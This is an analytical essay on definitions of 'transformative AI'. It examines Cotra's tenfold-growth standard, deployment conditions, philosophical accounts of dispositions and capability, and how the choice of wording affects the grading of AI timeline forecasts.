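|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dafoe, 2018 | "could lead to" | none | radical changes in welfare, wealth or power | Yes, if "could" means ability |
| Zhang and Dafoe, 2019 | "may be" | none | as profound as the industrial revolution | Not once people know that it is gone |
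| Karnofsky, 2021 | "powerful enough to" | none | a qualitatively different future | Yes |
| Direct Approach | "would precipitate" | "if deployed widely" | comparable to the industrial revolution | Yes |
| Cotra, 2020 | "must bring" | "if used everywhere it would be profitable to use" | a tenfold rise in the rate of economic growth | Yes, if profitable use would raise growth that much |

The Direct Approach and Cotra's definition are easier to apply because they replace "could" with "would, if". An evaluator can ask what would happen in the circumstances described instead of deciding what is possible in general. Popular explanations often leave the circumstances out. For example, Our World in Data contrasts human-level AI, which highlights capabilities, with transformative AI, which emphasises the impact the technology "would have" on the world. It does not state how widely people would be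 using the technology.

### Cotra's tenfold acceleration

Cotra's headline definition describes transformative AI as software that "has" an effect on the course of history at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. "Software" can mean one program or a collection, so the definition can cover a cluster of systems, but "has" suggests that the impact must actually occur. She introduces the deployment condition when she explains how large an impact she means.

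One definition measures AI's impact by the growth of the world economy. World output grew by about 0.1 percent a year before 1700 and about 1 percent a year after 1850, a tenfold acceleration. By analogy, transformative AI is software that would make growth ten times faster than it is now, provided people used it everywhere they profitably could. The world economy now grows by about 2 to 3 percent a year, so transformative AI would have to be able to raise growth to between 20 and 30 percent a year.

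An economy that grows by a constant fraction *g* each year doubles in ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + *g*) years. The results show how demanding the standard is:

| Annual growth | Time for the economy to double |
|---|---|
| 0.1 percent (before 1700) | about 690 years |
| 1 percent (after 1850) | about 70 years |
| 3 percent (upper end of today's range) | about 23 years |
| 20 percent | about 3.8 years |
| 30 percent | about 2.6 years |

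In her interview with Filan, Cotra described the same standard as a fall in the doubling time from 25 years to two and a half. Doubling in two and a half years requires growth of about 32 percent a year, slightly above the report's range.

Cotra requires a tenfold increase in the growth rate, so the industrial revolution meets her standard, though it would not meet a fixed threshold of 30 percent growth. But her standard depends on how fast the economy is already growing, so whether a given system qualifies could depend on when it arrives. If growth sank to 1 percent before advanced AI arrived, AI would only have to raise it to 10 percent, but if growth had already reached 5 percent, AI would have to raise it to 50 percent.

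Cotra told Filan that defining AI by its impact picks out what Open Philanthropy cares about and avoids arguments over whether a machine has feelings or can love. But she said it doesn't describe the AI itself, so she needed something more concrete for her forecast. She asked how much computation it would take to train a "transformative model", a single model that would cause the transition if many copies were deployed everywhere.

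She started with a virtual human, which could do the range of things a remote worker does about as well, as cheaply and as quickly. She thought this was somewhat more than would be needed to transform the economy. She estimated that the human brain performs the equivalent of about 10<sup>15</sup> basic arithmetic operations a second. Her central estimate for a transformative model was ten times that, mainly because engineered systems tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. She then estimated the year when a developer could afford to train a model of that size, and used it as a proxy for when transformative AI would arrive.

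The proxy fits a definition that requires only that AI could cause the change, because it depends on the price of computing, the efficiency of algorithms and developers' budgets, but not on how quickly employers change their ways of working. Using the proxy also means that the growth figures have little effect on the estimate. In a footnote to its guide to the report, Epoch AI says it suspects that Cotra would have used the same comparisons with biology under somewhat different definitions of transformative AI.

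### Counting from the year of development

Cotra concludes from her definition that if transformative AI is developed in year *Y*, the world economy would more than double by year *Y* + 4. The arithmetic is correct, since four years of 20 percent growth multiply output by 1.2<sup>4</sup>, or about 2.07. But the conclusion allows no time for adoption, because growth must reach 20 percent in the first year, which requires firms everywhere to be using the AI already wherever it is profitable.

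New technologies have spread much more slowly. Inference Magazine notes that the first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity did not overtake steam as the main source of horsepower in the American economy until 1920. The microprocessor appeared in 1971, and it took about 30 years for half of households to own a personal computer. The acceleration behind Cotra's factor of ten took place sometime between 1700 and 1850.

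Even if firms adopted AI several times faster than they adopted electricity, growth would rise too slowly to meet the timetable. Suppose that an AI is exactly as powerful as Cotra's definition requires, and that annual growth rises in equal yearly steps from 3 percent when the AI is developed to 20 percent ten years later. After four years, the economy is about 32 percent larger, and it doubles only during the eighth year.

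Adoption might speed up. Convergence Analysis observes that people have taken up recent technologies faster than older ones. It adds that "adoption" may be the wrong idea if transformative AI takes the form of agents, systems that act on their own to reach goals, because the pace would then depend on the agents' abilities and motivations. Either faster adoption or AI agents could shorten the delay. But a definition should not decide in advance whether the delay will shrink to nearly nothing, because that is an empirical question.

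The statement about year *Y* + 4 is defensible if it keeps the deployment condition and means that the economy would double by then if people used the AI from the start wherever it was profitable. It then describes the AI's power and is not a prediction. But the condition is easy to leave out. In Open Philanthropy's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, Cotra's colleague Tom Davidson reports her definition as AI that "drives" world output to grow at about 20 to 30 percent a year. Cotra told Filan that if someone dropped a transformative model into the world today, the economy would double within a couple of years.

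Taken literally, these statements imply that a system was not transformative if world output had not doubled four years after its completion. This is the realized reading with a deadline added. It makes the classification depend on how fast firms reorganise, which the condition about profitable use was meant to set aside. The ambiguity also matters to the later dispute over her forecast.

### Potential in definitions of AGI

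*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, gives the most direct defense of defining AI by its potential, though for AGI and not for transformative AI. It reviews nine definitions and proposes six principles that any good one should satisfy. Under the fourth, "Focus on Potential, not Deployment", a system that demonstrably performs the required tasks at the required level should count as AGI, whether or not anyone has put it to use.

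Morris and colleagues use the example of labour substitution. A definition that requires AI to have replaced a certain amount of human labour can be met only after employers deploy the system, whereas one that requires only the ability to replace that labour can be met beforehand. They object to requiring deployment because it adds legal and social hurdles unrelated to the technology, as well as ethical and safety concerns. The safety concern is especially serious because a developer would have to release a possibly dangerous system before it could confirm that the system was AGI.

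Morris and colleagues apply the principle to OpenAI's definition of AGI, which is based on economically valuable work. In their view, defining AGI by economic value implies that someone must deploy it to realise that value, but a system able to do the work might still produce no value for legal, ethical or social reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor draw the opposite conclusion from this dependence on society, because they doubt that laboratory tests can establish whether a system has the ability. Morris and colleagues want to remove the dependence by testing systems on tasks that resemble those people value in real life.

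The argument applies only partly to transformative AI. It gives good reasons not to require deployment, but Morris and colleagues define AGI by the tasks it can perform, so demonstrating those tasks can show that a system is AGI. Transformative AI must be able to change society, and demonstrating tasks does not by itself show that society would change. Morris and colleagues define "Competent AGI" as AI that at least matches the median skilled adult at a wide range of non-physical tasks, and separately predict that it "may precipitate rapid social change once achieved".

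### Does "could" include too much?

If AI only needs to be able to cause a huge change, the term "transformative AI" may cover almost anything. A simple program in a missile-warning system could mistake a flock of birds for an attack and start a nuclear war. That would radically change welfare and power, so the program would be transformative AI under a literal reading of Dafoe's wording, although nobody who uses the term means to include such programs.

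A stated deployment condition solves much of the problem. Under Cotra's condition, the missile-warning program doesn't qualify, because it would add very little to economic growth even if people used it wherever it was profitable. The condition also excludes far more useful software. Cotra thought it likely that neural networks trained with methods much like those of 2020 could automate, or make much more efficient, over 5 percent of the paid work people do, including customer service and routine programming. If such AI did 5 percent of all work for free, and the people it replaced moved to equally productive jobs, there would be a one-time rise in output of about 5 percent. Spread over five years, this would add about one percentage point a year to growth, while Cotra's standard requires an extra 18 to 27 points.

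Different conditions exclude different systems. A machine that can do every job, but at a thousand times the wage, might qualify under the Direct Approach, since that definition is based on what would happen if people deployed the machine widely, regardless of who would pay. It fails Cotra's condition because there is almost nowhere anyone could use it at a profit.

In a report for Open Philanthropy on how quickly AI might advance, Davidson narrowed "could" further by writing of AGI that "could readily" perform tasks. He explained in a footnote that "readily" means it would be profitable for organisations to do the engineering and change their workflows so that the AI can perform the task in practice. A system that diagnosed illnesses perfectly, but only in hospitals that had replaced all their equipment at ruinous expense, would not meet this condition even though it could do the job.

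Some recent forecasters define a milestone by a choice that a particular company would make. The AI Futures Model, described in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), predicts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The company need not fire anyone, so the definition concerns potential, but it specifies who is choosing and what the options are. The company's managers could make an informed judgment about which they would choose before any wider economic effect appeared. The definition can be this specific partly because the milestone is much smaller than an industrial revolution.

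A narrow condition can also exclude cases people care about. Convergence Analysis lists several ways AI might transform society without being highly general. In one, a totalitarian state uses AI to defeat its rivals and stay in power indefinitely. In another, a malicious person uses AI to develop and spread a virus that kills nearly everyone. Neither outcome depends on firms using AI wherever it is profitable or would make the world economy grow ten times faster. To include them, a definition would need a condition such as "if a government used it against its own citizens" or "if one person with hostile aims had access to it", and it would have to measure the change by something other than output.

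## Whether "could" makes it a capability definition

Once a deployment condition specifies how people use a system, only the system itself can vary. "AI that could transform the economy" then starts to look like a capability definition. Whether it is one depends on how completely the condition describes the circumstances.

Let *I*(*c*, *e*) be the size of the change that a system with capabilities *c* causes in circumstances *e*. The circumstances include who has access to the system, what the law permits, what computing costs and how much customers trust the results. Let *T* be the size of an industrial revolution on some agreed scale. On the realized reading, a system is transformative if *I*(*c*, *e*) reaches *T* in the circumstances it actually meets. On the potential reading, it is transformative if *I*(*c*, *e*) reaches *T* in at least one of a set *E* of allowed circumstances.

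Suppose that everyone agrees on what *E* contains and applies the same set to every system. An evaluator can then look for the largest impact that a given *c* produces anywhere in the set:

*M*(*c*) = the maximum of *I*(*c*, *e*) over all *e* in *E*

The system is transformative if *M*(*c*) is at least *T*. Since *M* depends only on *c*, the potential reading works as a capability threshold, and two systems with the same capabilities are always classified the same way. This includes the copy that the directors delete and the copy that a thief sells to firms around the world, which have the same *c*. On the realized reading, the two copies are classified differently because they meet different circumstances.

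This result depends on judging both copies against the same set of circumstances, *E*. If *E* meant "circumstances that the system's owner would allow", the set would be different for the directors' copy and the thief's copy, and the verdict would again depend on who held the software.

Until *E* is specified, the definition doesn't determine which systems qualify. Adding circumstances to *E* can add qualifying systems but never remove any. If *E* contains everything that is physically possible, almost any software qualifies, including the missile-warning program that mistakes birds for an attack. If *E* contains only what actually happens to each system, the potential reading becomes the same as the realized one. The word "could" alone allows either choice of *E*, or anything in between.

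Wordings with "would, if" narrow the set of circumstances to those that meet the stated condition, but many may remain. "If deployed widely", for example, covers wide deployment in both a boom and a war. Someone who requires a revolution in every such case has to consider the smallest impact in the set, while someone who requires it in only one case considers the largest. They are certain to agree only if the condition is specific enough to leave a single case.

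Narayanan and Kapoor argue that economic effects are a property of the world, which amounts to claiming that *e* matters as much as *c*. This is a good objection to leaving *E* unstated. A definition can still state *E*, although knowing what *I* would be in those circumstances is a further problem.

### An invented example

The numbers here are invented. Let impact, *I*, be the share of all work that AI does, and call a system transformative if it does at least half, so *T* = 0.5. Let *s* be the share of work that the system can do, and *a* the share of that work people use it for. Then *I* = *s* × *a*.

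A system might be able to do 70 percent of all work while people use it for only a tenth of that work (*a* = 0.1). Its impact is then 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, far below the threshold, so it fails on the realized reading. On the potential reading, the same software could pass or fail, depending on how high *a* could rise. If *a* could reach 1, impact could reach 0.70 and the system would pass. If law and cost prevent *a* from rising above 0.6, impact could reach only 0.42 and the system would fail.

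More generally, if the highest value of *a* that *E* allows is *m*, the greatest possible impact is *s* × *m*, so the system passes if *s* is at least 0.5/*m*.

| Highest level of use allowed, *m* | Ability required, 0.5/*m* | Does the system with *s* = 0.7 pass? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 0.625 | Yes |
| 0.6 | about 0.83 | No |
| 0.5 | 1 | No |
| 0.4 | 1.25, which is impossible | No |

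For any given *m*, an evaluator needs to measure only *s*, so each row of the table sets a capability threshold. But the threshold depends on an assumption about law and cost. With a cap of 0.4, even a system that can do all work could not be transformative.

An observer can't infer a system's ability from its impact. An impact of 0.07 could come from a system that can do only 7 percent of all work and is used for all of that work, or from a more capable system that is used for a smaller share of what it can do.

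Circumstances can change which abilities a system needs, as well as how much ability. Suppose half of all work is desk work and half is physical work. An office system can do 90 percent of the desk work and 20 percent of the physical work, while a workshop system can do 20 percent of the desk work and 90 percent of the physical work. With no limit on use, each can do 55 percent of all work and passes. If a law restricts AI to 60 percent of the desk work it can do, the office system's greatest impact falls to 37 percent of all work and the workshop system's to 51 percent, so only the workshop system passes. If the law restricts physical work instead, only the office system passes. "Could transform the economy" therefore doesn't mark a point on a single scale of ability until someone has specified what the economy is like.

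### Fragile glass and unused software

Philosophers use the word "disposition" for properties such as fragility and solubility, which describe what a thing would do rather than what it has done. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) includes "ability" and "capability" among the words close in meaning to "disposition". A glass can be fragile without ever breaking, and software that never leaves a server might similarly be able to transform an economy.

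Philosophers usually describe a disposition by a stimulus, such as striking, and a manifestation, such as breaking. "Disposed to break when struck" states both, but "fragile" states neither, so people can disagree about whether shaking counts as a stimulus, or whether a house of cards that collapses has broken. Dafoe's "could lead to" also leaves the stimulus unstated, whereas Cotra's condition that AI is used wherever profitable supplies one. The philosopher David Lewis recommended translating the everyday word into a stated stimulus and manifestation before analysing what it is to have the disposition. People who argue about whether unused AI "could" transform the world often don't first state which stimulus and manifestation they mean.

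Rudolf Carnap tried to define words like "soluble" without making claims about what might have happened. His rule was that if something is put in water, it is soluble if and only if it dissolves. The rule doesn't determine whether sugar that is never put in water is soluble. A similar rule for AI would classify only deployed systems, so it would leave the deleted system unclassified. The realized reading is stricter because it classifies the deleted system as not transformative.

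To cover dry sugar, later philosophers, including Gilbert Ryle and W. V. Quine, adopted what is now called the simple conditional analysis. It says that a thing is disposed to give a response to a stimulus if and only if it would give that response if it underwent the stimulus. Definitions of transformative AI that use "would, if" have the same structure. Lewis (1997) held in *Finkish Dispositions* that C. B. Martin had decisively refuted the analysis with cases in which the stimulus itself adds or removes the disposition. Other philosophers found more counterexamples, and several of them match things that could happen to an AI system.

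One counterexample is a glass inside good packing material. It still seems fragile, but it would not break if struck, because the packing masks its disposition to break. The packed glass corresponds to AI that a company releases but that changes little because, for example, the law requires a doctor to repeat every diagnosis it makes. The system on the isolated server is more like a glass in a locked cupboard, which would break if struck but which nobody can reach. The directors prevent deployment without changing what it would lead to.

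Whether a government ban is a cupboard or packing depends on the choice of stimulus. If the stimulus is release, a ban on professional use after release is packing. If the stimulus is use wherever profitable, the answer depends on whether fines count as a cost. If they do, and they are high enough to make almost every use unprofitable, firms that use the system wherever it is profitable will hardly use it at all. The economy then barely changes, so the system fails Cotra's test. If "profitable" means profitable apart from the fines, the same system may pass. Cotra's phrase allows both interpretations.

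### Abilities that change on deployment

Lewis called a disposition finkish if it would vanish as soon as it was tested. In his example, a sorcerer is fond of a fragile glass and resolves that if anyone strikes it, he will cast a spell to toughen it before it can break. The untouched glass is fragile, yet it would not break if struck.

Critics replied that if the disposition lasts for even a moment after the blow, the glass should break, and if it vanishes instantly, the case is too strange to prove much. Lewis answered that dispositions often work through a process that takes time, such as the spread of tiny cracks, and that something may stop the process partway. An ordinary example is a live wire with a fast circuit-breaker, where current flows when someone touches the wire, but not for long enough to electrocute them.

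An economic transformation takes years, so a government would have plenty of time to interrupt it. The government might permit the release of a system and then, once unemployment began to rise, order the developer to remove the abilities responsible. Taken literally, "it would transform the economy if deployed" is false of that system, even though on the day of release the system has all the abilities it needs to do so.

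Lewis's repair was to ask what would happen if the thing kept the relevant internal property for long enough. For AI, this means supposing that the system keeps its abilities after release, in which case it might well transform the economy. The formula *I*(*c*, *e*) likewise holds *c* fixed while *e* varies.

The repair also handles the reverse case. Martin imagined a dead wire attached to a device that would make it live whenever a conductor touched it. The wire would conduct if touched, but until then it is dead. Similarly, suppose a company releases a mediocre system and learns so much from customers' corrections that, two years later, an updated version can do most jobs. Releasing the original version would have led to a transformation, but that version never had the ability to cause one. A capability definition should therefore exclude the original version and include the updated one.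 The invented formula *s* × *a* can't represent this case, because ability in that formula doesn't change with use.

Lewis's repair does not help with packing, since a packed glass keeps its internal structure and still doesn't break when struck. It doesn't help with mimics either. Lewis described a man who hates styrofoam and tears apart any styrofoam dish he hears someone strike. The dish would break if struck, but it isn't fragile. Lewis suggested that a fragile thing has to break through a direct and standard process, which excludes the man's intervention.

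A similar requirement would exclude the missile-warning program without mentioning economic growth, because the weapons and the people who fired them would cause the destruction. But people know how glass normally breaks because they have often seen it break. Nobody has seen AI transform a society, so nobody can yet say what the standard process for that is.

### Dispositions that depend on the surroundings

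Some philosophers defend the simple conditional analysis by denying that the packed glass is disposed to break when struck. According to Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen, the glass has a different disposition, which is to break when struck without the packing. In the same way, a banned system cannot transform the economy as things stand but could if the government lifted the ban. Both statements can be true because they refer to different sets *E*. Two people who disagree about whether the banned system is transformative may therefore agree about everything it would do.

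Lewis thought dispositions belong to things themselves. Two glasses that are exactly alike inside have the same dispositions under the same laws of nature, even if a sorcerer protects one of them. This principle supports treating the deleted copy and the stolen copy the same way.

It is harder to accept for economic effects, because they depend on statutes, wages and rival products as well as on the laws of nature. Sydney Shoemaker's example of a key is closer to the economic case. His key can no longer open his front door once somebody changes the lock, even though the key itself has not changed. Likewise, a system that could transform today's economy might do nothing for an economy in which every firm already had something better.

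Jennifer McKitrick concluded from such examples that some dispositions are extrinsic, meaning that they depend partly on a thing's surroundings. Her other examples include vulnerability and visibility. Seungbae Park rejects both her definition and her examples. Another reply is that the key's only relevant disposition is to open locks of a certain type, and that it keeps this disposition whatever happens to the door.

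The reply about the key also applies to AI. A system may keep, for as long as it exists, the ability to transform an economy that has certain laws, prices and technologies. That ability belongs to the software and doesn't depend on outside events, but only because its description specifies the economy. Without that specification, a new law can change whether the same system counts as transformative.

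Adding "under normal conditions" does not supply the description. Critics of the same move for fragility say it risks being empty, since "it would break if struck under normal conditions" may mean only that it would break unless something stopped it. In *Unfinkable Dispositions*, Handfield (2008) proposed more definitely that conditions are ideal when nothing outside the object would remove or block the disposition and the actual laws of nature apply. He conceded that this is not a satisfying analysis.

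For AI, someone would still have to decide which features of society count as interference and which are ordinary conditions of use. A ban looks like interference. The need for enough power stations and the need for managers to trust the results look like ordinary conditions. A rule that only licensed professionals may give legal advice could count as either, because it limits how AI can be used but existed long before AI and wasn't written to restrain it.

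David Manley and Ryan Wasserman avoid listing exceptions by counting cases. On their account, a glass is disposed to break when struck if it would break in a suitable proportion of the cases in which something strikes it. For AI, this would replace "in at least one member of *E*" with "in enough of *E*". If *a* could be anywhere between 0 and 1, with equal weight on equal ranges, the invented system with *s* = 0.7 reaches the threshold when *a* is at least 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71, which is about 29 percent of cases. A system that can do all work reaches the threshold in 50 percent of cases.

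This method can show that one system has more transformative potential than another, and it prevents a single freak case from settling the matter. But the percentages depend on the weights, so someone who thinks that low levels of use are much more typical would get smaller figures for both systems. Manley and Wasserman face the same difficulty with glasses, because they need a way to weigh an endless variety of cases.

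### Ordinary capability claims have conditions too

"Could transform the economy" may be a capability claim even though its truth depends on conditions outside the system. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, show that plain claims about what AI can do also depend on conditions.

They start with a man who may be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. A tester has to choose the vases, the lighting, how long the man may look, and what counts as a right answer. Testing a language model requires similar choices. The tester has to turn each question into a prompt, pick a method for selecting words from the model's calculations, and decide whether to supply worked examples or tell the model to reason step by step. Changing any of these can raise the score without altering the model.

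Harding and Sharadin think most practitioners implicitly hold that a model can do a task if it does the task reliably under some set of background conditions. This view has the same form as the potential reading, since both involve searching a range of circumstances for one in which the effect appears.

Harding and Sharadin consider this account incomplete. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model reliably gives the right answer, but it isn't adding. A tester can discover this by changing 23 to 24, because the model will still output 57. Harding and Sharadin therefore add a conditional. A model can do a task if, in some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". By this they mean that the best explanation of the model's output is that the output is directed at the task. They don't assume that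 the model has intentions.

Reliability matters because a program that emits random words has some chance of producing any text, including a correct proof, but nobody would say that it can prove theorems. Technical papers have begun to state how reliable a model must be. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a task as within a model's capability when its probability of success, under a given computing budget, reaches a chosen threshold. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar test items, so one failed question does not show that an ability is missing. Whether a model counts as capable therefore depends on the threshold or grouping that the tester chooses.

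Harding and Sharadin also apply the idea of masking to software. Suppose a developer adds a perfect filter that blocks all the hate speech a model would otherwise produce. The model keeps its general ability to produce hate speech, but lacks that ability as deployed with the filter. Similarly, a ban on AI in the workplace masks a system's ability to do people's jobs.

It is also unclear whether the filter is part of the system or part of its circumstances. Harding and Sharadin suggest treating whatever stays fixed in every evaluation as part of the model. If a company never runs its model without the filter, the filter arguably belongs in *c*, but if the company can switch it off, it belongs in *e*. A verdict about what "the system" could do to society therefore depends on this choice as well as on circumstances such as laws and prices.

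To check whether a system "can add", a tester can easily rewrite the prompt and run the test again. Checking whether it "could transform the economy" might require changing employment law, lowering the price of computing and persuading a million firms to reorganise. A tester can't arrange all that, so the claim has to rest on a prediction. Although this makes the claim harder to check, the system's abilities can still determine whether it is true once the circumstances are fixed.

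A more important difference is who acts, the model or the people using it. Harding and Sharadin separate what a model can do from what a person can do by using it, and leave the second subject for other work. Transforming an economy seems to belong to that second subject. People would do it with AI, mostly by accident, because a firm that adopts AI wants lower costs or better products, not a tenfold increase in world growth. So it would be strange to test whether a model's output was "directed at" an industrial revolution, the way one can test whether it was directed at addition. Being able to do the tasks that firms would give the AI is a capability in the ordinary sense, while the revolution would be a consequence of many people using such capabilities.

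### Picking out an ability by its effect

Suppose an engineer calculates that a bridge will collapse under any vehicle heavier than 20 tonnes. The council could put up a sign banning vehicles over 20 tonnes, or one banning vehicles that would break the bridge. At first, both signs would ban the same vehicles. Drivers could follow the first sign by checking their vehicle's weight at a weighbridge, but they would need the engineer's calculation to follow the second. If the council later strengthens the bridge, the first sign will ban some vehicles that could cross safely. The second will still be accurate but will apply to fewer vehicles.

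"AI that could cause an industrial revolution in circumstances *E*" picks out a set of abilities by their effect, without saying which abilities they are. Karnofsky's majority-of-jobs test specifies the abilities directly. Even if both definitions applied to exactly the same systems, they would not mean the same thing, and they would apply to different systems if the economy changed.

Converting one description into the other requires knowing the function *I*. The invented example gave the formula, which made it easy to convert "could do at least half of all work where the cap is 0.6" into "can do at least 83 percent of all work". No engineer has a comparable calculation for a real economy.

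Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone define their levels by the potential for change of a given size, and they leave the question of which AI developments could lead to each level to future research. They suggest that AI that learns to make decisions from large stores of recorded data might have effects as broad as electricity's, as might software that people can operate by talking to it. For change on the scale of the industrial revolution, they propose systems that can do the majority of economically relevant tasks, whether as one general intelligence or as many separate services.

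These suggestions could all be wrong without affecting the definition. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone acknowledge that some people doubt whether even human-level AI could match the industrial revolution on its own, and that others expect such an impact well before AI reaches human level. Both groups can accept the definition because it doesn't depend on which abilities matter. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also ask why steam power changed society on a different scale from electricity. If historians cannot yet explain that difference for technologies they have studied for generations, we are far from having a reliable function for future AI.

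Philosophers have a similar dispute about fragility. One glass may break easily because of its irregular atomic structure and another because of weak bonds between its molecules. Elizabeth Prior and her colleagues conclude that fragility is the property of having some structure or other that leads to breaking, and not either structure itself. D. M. Armstrong instead identified each disposition with whatever underlies it. As Lewis noted, a drawback of this view is that fragility may turn out to be different properties in different things.

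"Able to cause an industrial revolution" makes the most sense on Prior's model. One system might have this property because it can do the work of scientists, and another because it can do most office and factory jobs. The two systems might have no tasks in common, so a tester who knows only that a system has the property can't predict how it will do on a given task.

The same feature limits what the property can explain. Molière mocked a scholar who explained that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", which means only that something in it puts people to sleep. "The economy was transformed because the AI was able to transform it" has the same problem. Describing which tasks the AI took over, and why that raised growth, would explain the transformation.

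Whether a prediction is informative also depends on which kind of description it uses. "AI that can do most jobs would transform the economy" is a substantial claim, which would be refuted if firms used such AI everywhere and little changed. "AI that would transform the economy if widely used would transform it if widely used" is true by definition. Someone who defines transformative AI by its potential effect therefore makes no prediction about AI until they separately state which abilities they expect to produce that effect.

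### How the wordings compare

Once *E* is fixed, the potential reading sorts systems by ability, as a capability definition does. But the word "could" does not fix *E*, and sorting systems by ability does not specify which ability they need. The reading is more accurately called a capability definition relative to a stated world, and even this fits only wordings that describe the world in enough detail to determine whether a system qualifies. Most do not, and are better described as placeholders for a capability that has yet to be named.

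These descriptions can overlap. A definition may state the circumstances carefully and still not name a single task.

| Wording | Does it state the circumstances? | Does it name the tasks? | What kind of definition it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2016, jobs and wages | Only that the cost must be close to that of employing people | Yes | A capability definition |
| Karnofsky, 2021, PASTA | No, and it needs no economic conditions | Yes, those needed to speed up science | A capability definition |
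| Growiec and colleagues, 2026 | "if implemented" | Yes, every economically valuable task | A capability definition with a predicted effect attached |
| Cotra, 2020 | For the most part: profitable use and today's growth rate | No | A capability threshold relative to a stated world, and a placeholder for the tasks |
| Direct Approach | In part: wide deployment | No | A placeholder |
| Dafoe, 2018, if "could" means ability | No | No | A placeholder |
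| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone | No | No | A placeholder |
| Zhang and Dafoe, 2019 | No | No | A statement of uncertainty about effects |

Karnofsky's majority-of-jobs test depends slightly on the state of the world, because a fall in the price of computing could bring an unchanged system within the test's cost limit. Cotra's condition depends on it more, since cheaper computing would make more uses profitable. To get a fixed threshold from her definition, an evaluator would have to specify a year's prices and wages and whether existing law applies. Even then, the evaluator would know only that some level of ability is sufficient, and would need an economic model to find out which level.

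Morris and colleagues define AGI by tasks, so they don't face this gap. Cotra filled it with her virtual remote worker, and Karnofsky with AI that can do the work of science. A system could meet Karnofsky's description and still be unable to handle a payroll or a customer's complaint, so someone testing for "transformative" abilities would run different tests depending on whose description they used.

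## What the wording does to forecasts

A forecast of transformative AI can be right on one reading and wrong on the other. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalled that her 2020 report had put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at roughly 15 percent. Suppose that at the end of 2036 a company has a system that would raise world economic growth to 20 percent a year if firms used it wherever it was profitable, but hardly any firm has bought it and growth is still 3 percent. Transformative AI has arrived on the potential reading but not on the realized reading.

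Forecasters often grade a probability by its Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Cotra's 15 percent would score (0.15 − 1)<sup>2</sup>, or about 0.72, on the potential reading and 0.15<sup>2</sup>, or about 0.02, on the realized one. A forecast of 50 percent would score 0.25 on either reading. Even if everyone agreed about what had happened, Cotra's forecast would score much worse or much better than that, depending on the reading.

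### Affordability, development and impact

Cotra's calculation doesn't quite match either reading. She estimated when it would become affordable to train a transformative model. She first estimated how many arithmetic operations the training would take with the methods of 2020. Her central estimates, based on several comparisons with biology, ranged from about 10<sup>28</sup> operations to 10<sup>41</sup>, roughly the computation that all animal brains performed over the course of evolution. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of the time, had needed about 10<sup>23</sup>.

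Cotra then projected how quickly better algorithms would reduce the requirement, how quickly computing would get cheaper, and how much developers would be willing to spend. Her forecast is the year when a developer can first afford a large enough training run. Karnofsky wrote in 2021 that training a model ten times the size of a human brain on the hardest human tasks would cost around a million trillion dollars, far more than the world's total wealth. Cotra expected costs to fall until they met rising budgets, which she thought could eventually reach $1 trillion or more.

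Cotra's median forecast was about 2050, while Karnofsky's summary puts the 50 percent point at about 2055. This difference is small compared with the possible delays between transformative AI becoming affordable, being developed and having its impact.

A developer who can afford the computing may still be unable to build the system. Karnofsky noted that it would also have to hire researchers, run experiments and find a way for the model to practise the key tasks a huge number of times, which might be too difficult. The system could also be developed earlier than projected if, for instance, someone combined many specialised systems to automate science without one enormous training run. Cotra thought her median would be useful even if transformative AI were developed very differently.

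The impact on growth would come later still, or never, and nothing in Cotra's calculation estimates its date.

### The dispute of December 2025

Five years after the report, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2025) used it as evidence against its publisher, Open Philanthropy, in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. Yudkowsky has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. He believed that Open Philanthropy and people close to it had been badly wrong about when AI would arrive and how likely it was to ruin humanity, and that these beliefs had controlled funding. His main example on timing was Cotra's estimate, which he described as a median of 30 years to AGI. He invited people who knew the organisation to correct him.

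One commenter objected that Cotra had forecast transformative AI, not AGI. She defined transformative AI by a tenfold acceleration in economic growth. The commenter called this a very extreme standard, denied that events had falsified the forecast, and thought a median of about 2050 was still reasonable. The commenter's own median for the same milestone was around 2045.

Other participants accepted more of Yudkowsky's criticism. One, who had worked at a research centre that Open Philanthropy funded, defended Cotra's general approach but agreed that its dates were too late. This participant thought the main reason was that she had left out how AI would speed up progress before transformative AI arrived, which Davidson addressed in a later model. The participant also doubted that the median had much affected grants for technical research, since scenarios in which AI arrives soon are easier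 to influence and people therefore usually prefer to act on them.

Another participant compared Cotra's record with Yudkowsky's, including his even-odds bet in 2017 that AI would kill everyone by January 1, 2030. To make the comparison, this participant guessed that a 2050 median for transformative AI would have meant about 2056 for AI able to kill all humans and run the economy by itself. The participant did not calculate the extra six years, but at least recognized that the two forecasts concerned different events.

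If Cotra's forecast is about growth that actually happens, the commenter is right that it has not been falsified. World output isn't growing at anything like 20 percent a year, and before 2050 only an early acceleration could count against a 2050 median. But this reading requires a forecast of adoption, which Cotra didn't make. Suppose that a developer can first afford the training run in 2032 and builds the system at once, but firms take 18 years to adopt it widely enough for growth to accelerate. The forecast of 2050 would then be right only because its affordability date was 18 years too late, which happened to equal the adoption delay it left out.

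Affordability is easier to check, and the evidence on it favours Yudkowsky's view that the date was too late. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reports John Crox's comparison of earlier forecasts with data and projections from Epoch. The comparison uses "effective compute", the computing available for training multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, whereas Epoch's figures imply 10.7-fold. The largest error was in algorithmic efficiency, which rose by about 200 percent a year when Cotra had expected about 30 percent. She had warned that she had spent less time on this part of her model than on any other.

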